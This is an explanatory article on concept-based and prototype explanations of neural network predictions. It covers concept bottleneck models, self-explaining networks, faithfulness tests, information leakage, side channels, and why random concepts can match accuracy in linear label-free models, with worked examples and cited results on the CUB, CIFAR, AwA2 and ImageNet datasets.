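# Concept-based and prototype explanations of neural network predictions

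## What does it mean for a neural network to explain its own prediction?

Concept-based and prototype explanations describe the reasons for a neural network's output in terms a person can recognise, either a named property such as "hooked beak" or a resemblance to a stored picture. Researchers can extract such explanations from a trained network, or they can build the network so that it computes every prediction from those terms. A network built this way is called a self-explaining model. Its explanation is part of the calculation that produced the answer, though researchers disagree about how much that guarantees.

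Most of the work concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and return one label from a fixed list, such as a species. A neural network does this in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels mostly match the ones people gave to the training images. The input list holds pixel values, but the lists in later layers have no such obvious meaning. Each is a vector, a point in a space with perhaps hundreds of dimensions, called the latent space. Images that should get the same label tend to end up near each other there, but nothing in ordinary training makes a single coordinate represent something people can name.

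The last layer is often linear, which makes it much simpler than the layers before it. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers z:

score for class k = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + b

Each class has its own weights, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone can look up the weights, and each product w·z is exactly the amount that one coordinate added to the score. But a person can't interpret "coordinate 212 added 1.8 to the score for parrot" without knowing what coordinate 212 represents. If it were a score from 0 to 1 for "hooked beak", this photograph scored 0.9, and the weight for parrot were 2, a person could understand the same 1.8 as a reason for the prediction. Self-explaining models are intended to have coordinates with meanings like this.

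The readable units are mainly concepts and prototypes. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) uses a bird classifier as its running example. In that classifier, "beak" is a concept that people chose in advance, and a unit in the network indicates whether a beak is present. A prototype is a training example or a piece of one, such as the patch of a training photograph that shows a parrot's hooked beak. The survey counts prototypes as a type of concept, but it helps to keep the terms separate because a concept has a name, while a prototype is shown as a picture. Concept bottleneck models compute the label from concept scores alone, while prototype networks such as ProtoPNet compute it from similarities to stored examples.

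### Explaining afterwards or by construction

The alternative is to train a network for accuracy and explain it later with a post-hoc method, a separate procedure that leaves the finished model unchanged. A saliency map, for instance, colours the pixels that most affect the output. Post-hoc methods can also use concepts. In TCAV, which Poeta and colleagues describe, the researcher freezes the network, collects images with and without a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups in latent space, and measures how the score for a class responds as the latent vector moves in the concept's direction. Post-hoc methods don't reduce the model's accuracy, and they are the only option for a model that nobody can retrain. But as Poeta and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that the model uses the concepts at all.

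In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for building explanations into the model. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where.

Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain them, because an imitation can compute the same outputs differently. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.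 Saliency maps show which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not what it does with them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

Rudin proposes, at least for high-stakes decisions, using a model whose form a person can follow, so that the explanation is the calculation itself. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, describes a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It explains that accuracy has to fall if the concepts leave out something the task needs. Adding concepts or a more complicated final stage can restore accuracy, but makes the model harder to read.

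Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin also uses the Rashomon set argument to give a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. Finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can understand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) go further and find "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff".

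The strongest of this evidence comes from tables, where each column already has a meaning. Individual pixels don't, so an interpretable image model first has to construct units that people can understand. Rudin and colleagues cite image networks that lost no accuracy on benchmarks, including early concept bottleneck models, but this part of their case has weakened. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are often significantly less accurate than black boxes once researchers control for leakage, which is information that a concept score carries beyond the concept it names. Some of the accuracy that seemed to refute the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may therefore have come from leakage, which makes concept scores harder to interpret.

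### A sum of concepts times relevance

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave an early general recipe for a self-explaining model in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They start from linear regression, which people can interpret because its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives a signed contribution, and the contributions are added together. They then make the model more general in steps while trying to keep those properties.

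Their first change lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that a deep network computes a fresh set θ(x) for every x. On its own this gives everything away: the model becomes nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. So they require the coefficients to vary slowly, which makes the model behave like a linear one in the neighbourhood of each input. They also replace raw pixels with a small number k of concept scores g₁(x), …, g_k(x). With F for the whole network, the result is

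F(x) = θ₁(x)·g₁(x) + θ₂(x)·g₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)·g_k(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is its relevance for this input. In classification, each class has its own set of relevances. The explanation lists each concept's presence and its relevance for the predicted class. The full definition also allows ways of combining the products other than a plain sum, provided that each product acts separately and that raising one never lowers the output.

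"Slowly" has an exact meaning. Around every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

for every x in the neighbourhood. If the concepts barely change, the relevances may barely change either. Since this is hard to impose directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a proxy. If θ(x) really acted as a set of fixed coefficients on the concepts, the chain rule would make the gradient of F with respect to the input equal to θ(x) multiplied by the matrix of derivatives of g. Training adds a penalty for the gap between the two, and a constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against accuracy.

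When nobody has supplied concepts, the network learns them. It is trained to produce concept scores from which a decoder can reconstruct the input, with only a few concepts active at a time. A person then interprets each concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

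The model's accuracy was encouraging for 2018. On MNIST it reached 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% with the heaviest one tried. It scored 82.02% on COMPAS data, against 78.54% for logistic regression, and 78.56% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, on par with similar-sized networks of the time. These tests are easy or small, so they show little about how the model would perform on harder images. The stability results are more informative. Adding faint noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations of a standard network changed visibly. By the paper's own measure of stability, the self-explaining model beat every post-hoc method in the comparison. Its explanations could also help diagnose errors. When it labelled a deer as a ship, the concept scores suggested that a blue background was the cause.

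A deep network computes the relevance scores θ(x), so a reader can see that a concept received high relevance for an image but not why. In their image experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave this network a larger architecture than the one that computes the concepts. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that having a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that they are meaningful; without constraints, they may encode spurious correlations. A linear layer with fixed weights avoids this particular problem because the same weights apply to every image and a person can inspect them once.

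### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation, whether built in or added later, can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which an explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. A system classifies texts and highlights parts of them as its reasons, although the highlighted parts played no role in the classification. It highlights random content words when the classification is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the system when it is right and do better at their task.

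Asking people whether an explanation looks right, or measuring whether it helps them, therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. A judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one who has no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reply to Rudin that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers some language networks use to weigh one word against another, as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones, and they would grade faithfulness by degree, since a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found. Researchers have not settled on which tests to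 use. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, they still depend on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

A common proxy is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this by setting a concept's relevance to zero and recording how far the predicted probability fell. This test can show that a unit labeled "diagonal strokes" matters to the output, but not that the unit detects diagonal strokes.

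The explanation "parrot, because of the hooked beak" is faithful only if two conditions are met. First, a hooked beak in the input photograph must have caused the high score on the readable unit, "hooked beak". Second, that high score must have raised the score for the label, "parrot".

When the label predictor (the stage that turns unit scores into a label) is linear, its weights show how each unit affects the label. Knab and colleagues find that linear predictors are by far the most popular choice for concept bottleneck models. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) points out that two-layer networks are also common, even though this stage is supposed to be interpretable. The paper instead proposes a decision tree that can pass an input to a black box. On bird photographs, a tree eight levels deep matched the accuracy of a concept model whose final network had 60,000 parameters,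 and it gave sufficient explanations for 57% of the data.

But a deep network computes the link from input to unit, and that network is as opaque as any other. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe how each link can fail. The label predictor may use information that the concepts do not express. Or it may use only the concept scores, while the network computes "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. Measuring accuracy will not reveal this second failure, which can even raise accuracy. *Clarity* (2026) describes models that gain accuracy this way, by using concepts that separate the classes well but are wrong for the image.

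### Birds and small photographs

Two datasets recur in the experiments. One is *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, usually called CUB, for which Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Paid online workers marked the position of 15 body parts in each picture and answered 28 questions about the bird, such as the colour of its belly. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes. CUB became the standard test for concept models because few datasets label both a bird's species and its appearance. Caltech warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers often use to pretrain networks, so a model may have already seen some of the test photographs.

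Saralajew and colleagues point out that the attribute labels for each image came from a single worker. To reduce noise in these labels, Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, took a majority vote within each species and dropped attributes that were then present in too few species. This left 112 concepts and gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so a bird facing away from the camera is still labelled with its species' beak shape. The species-level labels agree with the workers' judgements of individual images on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They also allow a shortcut, since a network that recognises the species can predict every concept label from it without detecting features such as the beak or wings.

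Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the attributes predict the species. They trained several kinds of classifier on the workers' labels for each image, without the photographs, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. The gap is wide enough to need explaining, even though 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The labels are noisy, and a photograph can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

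Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-100 as having 100 classes with 600 colour images each, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Every image has a fine label and a coarse one, and each of the 20 coarse classes contains five fine classes. "Vehicles 1", for example, covers bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train, while tanks and tractors fall under "vehicles 2". Some of the groupings are loose, and Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so they can show little detail such as the shape of a beak, and they have no attribute labels. The fine classes are the only human-readable units the dataset supplies, so a network might use a score for "bus" to predict "vehicles 1".

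## How does a concept bottleneck model turn concepts into a prediction?

In a concept bottleneck model, a network g turns the input x into a short list of concept scores, and the label predictor f computes the label y from those scores alone:

y = f(g(x))

Researchers had built earlier models of this kind to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a method that can convert almost any network. The researcher picks one layer, resizes it to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty for any difference between a unit's output and the annotation for its concept. Each training example therefore needs an input, a label for the final prediction and an annotation for every concept. The trained model needs only the input, because it predicts the concepts itself.

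### Correcting one prediction by hand

Knab and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a living room in which a model wrongly detects a bed. Suppose that such a model has three concepts, and that g gives the photograph the scores indoor 0.8, TV 0.7 and bed 0.8. Suppose also that f is linear, with these invented weights:

living room = indoor + 2·TV − 2·bed

bedroom = indoor − TV + 2·bed

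| Concept | Score | Added to "living room" | Added to "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| indoor | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| TV | 0.7 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| bed | 0.8 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The model predicts "bedroom", and the last column is its explanation: the bed added 1.6, being indoors added 0.8, and the TV took away 0.7. Being indoors adds 0.8 to both rooms, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Comparing the columns is more useful. The bed score puts "bedroom" ahead by 3.2, and the TV score reduces that lead by 2.1, to 1.1.

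A person who sees that the photograph contains no bed can intervene, without retraining the model, by setting the bed score to 0 and running f again. "Living room" now gets 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 and "bedroom" gets 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the prediction changes to "living room". In the new explanation, being indoors added 0.8 to "living room", the TV added 1.4, and the bed added nothing. Any bed score below 0.525 would have produced the right answer, so the error came from g's bed score and the weights in f can stay as they are.

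An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction because swelling and arthritis are correlated, even if reducing a patient's swelling would not improve the arthritis. The explanation describes what the model's output depends on, which may not be what causes the disease.

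### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes. In independent training, f learns to predict labels from the true concept annotations while g separately learns to predict the annotations from images. The two stages meet only when somebody uses the model. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to make this sum as small as possible over the training examples i:

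Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

L_Y measures the error in the predicted label, L_C measures the error in the predicted value of concept j, and λ sets how heavily concept errors count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle units have no set meaning. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method determines which concept scores f is trained on. Suppose g rarely gives a real bed a score above 0.6. An independently trained f has been trained only on beds marked 1, so it will treat 0.6 as weak evidence. A sequentially trained f can learn that 0.6 usually means a bed. Joint training can also change the bed score if doing so improves the label prediction, even when the new score matches the annotations less well. The score may then carry information beyond whether a bed is present, which is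 one form of leakage.

### Results on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. The first is to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 for knee X-rays, using 36,369 observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects X-rays from people with or at risk of osteoarthritis. The model's ten concepts are findings that radiologists use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second task is to identify the bird species in CUB photographs, using the 112 species-level attributes as concepts. The bird model has a linear f, like the room example. The X-ray model uses a small three-layer network for f, so people can read its concept scores but not how it combines them.

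| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The X-ray figures are root mean square errors, which give roughly the typical size of an error, measured in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts. An ordinary network has no concept units, so the researchers measured its concept errors by fitting linear classifiers to its internal layers afterwards. Those errors are clearly higher, which is evidence against expecting a network to learn the right concepts without guidance.

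On X-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. All three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network, and a sequential model with about a quarter of the data performed about as well as an ordinary one with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which everything is linear and the label depends only on the concepts. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they compare the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck with that of a direct regression. As the training set grows, the ratio is at most

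( (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and label noise that has ten times the variance of the concept noise, this equals one tenth. A bottleneck helps most when the input is large, the label is noisy, and the concepts are few and cleanly annotated.

The results were less favourable for bird classification, where independent and sequential training gave accuracy more than six percentage points below the ordinary network's. Joint training reduced the difference to 2.4 points, but unlike the other two, it lets the label influence how the model learns the concepts.

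In a further test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds from their photographs onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training, and the researchers shuffled these pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect the same benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

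### How much do corrections help?

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the annotated values and recomputed the label. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the lowest error, as expected, since its f had learned from true concept values. It had done slightly worse than the other schemes before any correction, so a developer has to decide whether accuracy with or without corrections matters more.

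Corrections don't always help. When the researchers lowered λ to 0.01 on the X-ray task, the joint model's concept scores matched the annotations less closely, and inserting the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when a linear layer replaced the three-layer f, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, which is a problem for the whole approach because the linear f is the version that people can interpret.

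Correcting the bird models takes more work because, in the sequential and joint versions, f receives raw scores on an open-ended scale instead of probabilities, so no number obviously means "definitely present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

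Accuracy on birds rose substantially once the researchers corrected several groups of attributes. But the "true" values they used were species-level labels, and a full set of those identifies the species, so correcting every concept in effect supplies the answer. The X-ray result is better evidence because radiologists annotated each knee separately, though no radiologist worked with the model in either experiment.

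### When a needed concept is missing

The design guarantees that the model's prediction depends on the photograph only through the concept scores. It can't guarantee that the true label does. For a bottleneck to lose nothing, the label must be independent of the input given the concepts, which statisticians write as y ⊥ x | c. Once somebody knows the true concepts, looking at the photograph must tell them nothing more about the label. A concept set with this property is complete. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) expresses the condition in terms of information:

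I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much information the input X adds about the label Y once the concepts C are known. If the room classifier also had to recognise hotel rooms, its three concepts would be incomplete, because a bedroom and a hotel room can both be indoors with a bed and a TV, and no choice of f could then separate them.

*Concept Embedding Models*, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), includes a task that makes it easy to measure the information lost when some concepts are missing. They took eight yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class. The models received annotations for only six of the attributes, and knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

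In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) removed concepts from complete sets to measure how much accuracy fell. One of their datasets, AwA2, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. With all 85 animal attributes, a bottleneck model with hard concepts, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept, reached 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for a black box. With nine attributes, its accuracy fell to 68.2%, while the black box stayed at 92.5%. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine attributes reached only 76.2%, so missing information accounts for most of the drop.

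Reducing the number of concepts from 112 to 22 lowered the hard model's accuracy on CUB from 69.6% to 47.9%. The true values of the remaining 22 concepts would have allowed 84.9% accuracy, so missing information can't be the only problem. The smaller set probably also left fewer correct concepts to compensate for each wrong one.

Researchers disagree about whether CUB is complete. Marcou and colleagues treat the 112 concepts as complete because the species-level labels predict the species perfectly. Saralajew and colleagues call the dataset incomplete because the workers' annotations of individual photographs predict the species much less accurately. Those annotations are the relevant labels if an explanation is supposed to describe the bird in the picture.

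Even with a complete set of concepts, a readable f may be unable to predict the label. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of them can compute it.

### Giving each concept a vector

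One remedy is to let each concept carry more than a single number. In the concept embedding models that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed, the network computes two vectors from the image for every concept i. One, cᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, cᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A small scoring function takes the pair and outputs the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

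ĉᵢ = pᵢ·cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)·cᵢ⁻

The label predictor f receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. In the image experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so f received 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts. The user still sees only the 112 probabilities. To intervene on a concept with pᵢ = 0.1, the user sets pᵢ to 1, which replaces the mixture with cᵢ⁺ alone. Training replaces each concept's predicted probability with its true value at random a quarter of the time, so that f learns to respond to such changes.

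This recovers most of the lost accuracy. On the CelebA task, the model was about five points more accurate than a similar network trained without concepts. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, concept embedding models reached 91.9% accuracy with nine animal attributes, compared with 68.2% for the hard bottleneck, and 64.8% with 22 bird attributes, compared with 47.9%.

The drawback is that a concept's score no longer determines the concept's contribution to the prediction. Two photographs can both score 0.8 for "bed" while f receives different vectors for them. If f is linear, a person can add up the 16 products for "bed" to get one contribution, but its size also depends on whatever else the vector encodes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" separated birds with white wings from birds without, and that within each group, birds of the same species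 lay close together. They present this as a sign of richer meaning, but it also shows that the white-wings vector carries information about the species.

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much information a concept embedding model's displayed scores leave out. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from those scores alone, and it reached 69.7% accuracy, against 76.9% for the model itself. For a model trained on annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. In both cases, a similar classifier with access to the full vectors came close to the model's own accuracy, so the vectors contain information that an explanation listing only the scores omits.

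### Adding an unnamed channel

A hybrid model keeps one number per concept and adds a residual channel r(x), also called a side channel, which carries information that has no name:

y = f(g(x), r(x))

Hybrid models use information beyond the named concepts, most obviously to make up for missing ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another motive, from work by Havasi and colleagues. If the extra information can reach the label separately, less of it has to be encoded in the concept scores. Some hybrids put unnamed units in the same list as the concept scores. Others compute a separate residual score for each class and add it to the score from the concepts. In the room example, the explanation might then list indoor +0.8, TV +1.4, bed −1.6 and other +3.0. A reader can see that "other" determined the prediction but can't find out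 what it represents.

Koh and colleagues had already suggested such a channel in 2020, but warned that it would make clean interventions impossible. If r(x) also encodes the presence of a bed, setting the bed score to 0 leaves that evidence in r(x). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed the problem in 2022: they found that correcting concepts in hybrid models had little effect on accuracy.

Later work suggests that training can fix much of this. Marcou and colleagues found that a model with 20 unnamed units still responded to corrections, while one with 500 hardly did. Both responded strongly after training with an added penalty for predicting the wrong label once the true concepts had been put in. Their model also adjusts the residual channel when a person corrects a concept. It treats concepts and unnamed units as jointly Gaussian, so it learns which ones tend to rise and fall together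 and shifts the related units accordingly. With 22 bird concepts, its accuracy was 68.2% before any correction and over 90% with every concept corrected. A linear classifier given the true concepts reaches only 84.9%, so the residual channel was supplying useful information of its own.

A model can respond well to corrections and still be hard to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is good enough. When concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck can explain only the part of the task its concepts cover, and a hybrid can explain the same part while being far more accurate. On the reduced bird task, a hybrid with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The hybrid also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species matched between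 the two models, compared with 4.45 between two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. Without the penalty during training, the hybrid's overlap fell to 2.01.

But the five largest weights show little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to interventions even when it still gets a lot of information about the label through the side channel. They measure this directly by replacing the channel's output with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly on this measure, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient to predict the label.

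Sometimes a model's reliance on the channel is easy to remove. Debot and Marra trained a linear model to predict whether a CelebA face is young, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed units. After they penalised dependence on the channel, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, however, models with a linear f were accurate only when they depended wholly on the channel, and very inaccurate without it. The case for partial explanations is stronger when developers report how much a model depends on the channel, because otherwise a user can't tell whether the concepts account for most of a prediction or almost none of it.

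### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

According to Debot and Marra, by 2025 models with side channels often performed about as well as black boxes, whatever concepts they had. Marcou and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a strict bottleneck can also match a black box if its concepts are complete. Strict bottlenecks still tend to perform worse than black boxes on larger and more varied image collections, where nobody has a complete list of concepts.

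In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared bottlenecks that used concepts proposed by a language model with linear classifiers applied directly to the output of the same pretrained image network. On ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the bottleneck reached 82.3% accuracy and the direct classifier 91.3%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the bottleneck reached 33.6% and the direct classifier 47.3%. Training the label predictor to match both the correct labels and the direct classifier's scores raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365.

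A stronger image network helped more. With the best one Tapli and colleagues tried, the gap on ImageNet100 shrank to less than half a point (96.1% against 96.6%). They have not yet established whether these models also use label information from outside the named concepts. If the models do, a bottleneck that relied on its concepts alone would lose more accuracy than this gap suggests.

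## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A concept score can explain a prediction only if the unit that produces it responds to the property the unit is named after. Knab and colleagues divide this problem into two tasks. The first, semantics, is deciding which concepts a model should have and what they mean. The second, grounding, is connecting each concept to patterns in the input, so that the "hooked beak" unit scores high when a photograph shows a hooked beak. A model can have a sensible list of concepts and still ground them incorrectly.

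A concept can be named before or after a network learns it. In the top-down approach, developers choose and name the concepts, then train units to detect them, as Koh and colleagues did with 112 bird attributes. A unit may learn something other than the property it is named after. In the bottom-up approach, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in a network's latent space, and a person or a language model then names them. The name may describe only part of the pattern.

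The top-down approach normally needs concept labels for every training image, and few datasets have them. Two methods from 2023 made concept bottleneck models practical without such labels, but they made it harder to check whether each concept means what its name says.

### Borrowed and generated concept labels

Both methods start from a trained image network, freeze its weights and remove its last layer. The remaining network (the backbone) turns each image into a feature vector z. The developer adds a small layer that turns z into concept scores, and a label predictor that turns the scores into a label.

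Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced, take their concept labels from another dataset, such as Broden, a collection of images annotated with many concepts. As in TCAV, a researcher uses striped and unstriped Broden images to find a direction for "striped" in the backbone's latent space. A photograph from the actual task then gets a "striped" score, which measures how far its feature vector extends in that direction. Unlike TCAV, the method also changes the classifier by replacing its last layer with a new label predictor that receives only the concept scores. The result is therefore a self-explaining model, although it is called post-hoc.

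Label-free concept bottleneck models, by Oikarinen and colleagues, need no concept labels from people. A language model such as GPT-3 proposes concepts from the class names. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, then scores every training image for every concept. Its image encoder and text encoder map matching images and texts to nearby vectors in a shared latent space, so the similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "hooked beak" can serve as the image's label for that concept. The new layer learns to reproduce these similarities from the backbone's features. A variant called VLG-CBM replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions and marks each concept as present or absent.

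### Why random concepts can score well

In many of these models the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear, which has an awkward consequence. Suppose the backbone produces d features. The concept layer multiplies them by a matrix A that has one row for each of k concepts, so the concept scores are c = Az. For a given class, the label predictor has a row of weights v and computes

score = vc = vAz

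A classifier with no concepts at all would apply some weights w directly to the features and compute wz. The two models give the same score for every image if vA = w. When A has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, the matrix AᵀA has an inverse, and a suitable v always exists:

v = w(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, so that vA = w(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀA = w

The derivation doesn't depend on what the rows of A mean. It requires at least as many concepts as features, and a matrix of random numbers with that many rows has full column rank with probability 1.

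Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best direct classifier scores "parrot" as 4z₁ + 3z₂. Somebody picks two concept directions at random and calls z₁ + 2z₂ "hooked beak" and 3z₁ + z₂ "green wings". Adding the two concept scores gives exactly 4z₁ + 3z₂. The concept model is therefore as accurate as the direct classifier, and its score can be split into contributions from "hooked beak" and "green wings", even though the names have nothing to do with the numbers they label.

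The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Tapli and colleagues tested whether it does on ImageNet100 by replacing the concepts in a linear label-free model with random strings such as "yeoxs", or with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% with either list, close to the 88.0% that a linear model reached with relevant concepts. The training penalty on the label predictor's weights, meant to keep explanations short, did not prevent the model from classifying accurately with irrelevant concepts.

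Random concepts can preserve the information in a network's features even when there are far fewer concepts than features. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's feature vectors don't fill the latent space. If the vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. If they lie on a curved surface, the number of random concepts needed to preserve the distances between them grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of d. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added random concepts. Models with concepts from Broden, GPT-3 or ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random concepts.

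High label accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the concept names being right, since the same algebra applies whether or not the concepts are grounded.

Tapli and colleagues respond by making the concept layer non-linear. They split it into two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices no longer multiply into one, so the concept set can affect accuracy. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy by about 25 points and made it vary more between training runs. However, the change also reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%, and training the label predictor to imitate a direct classifier recovered only part of that drop.

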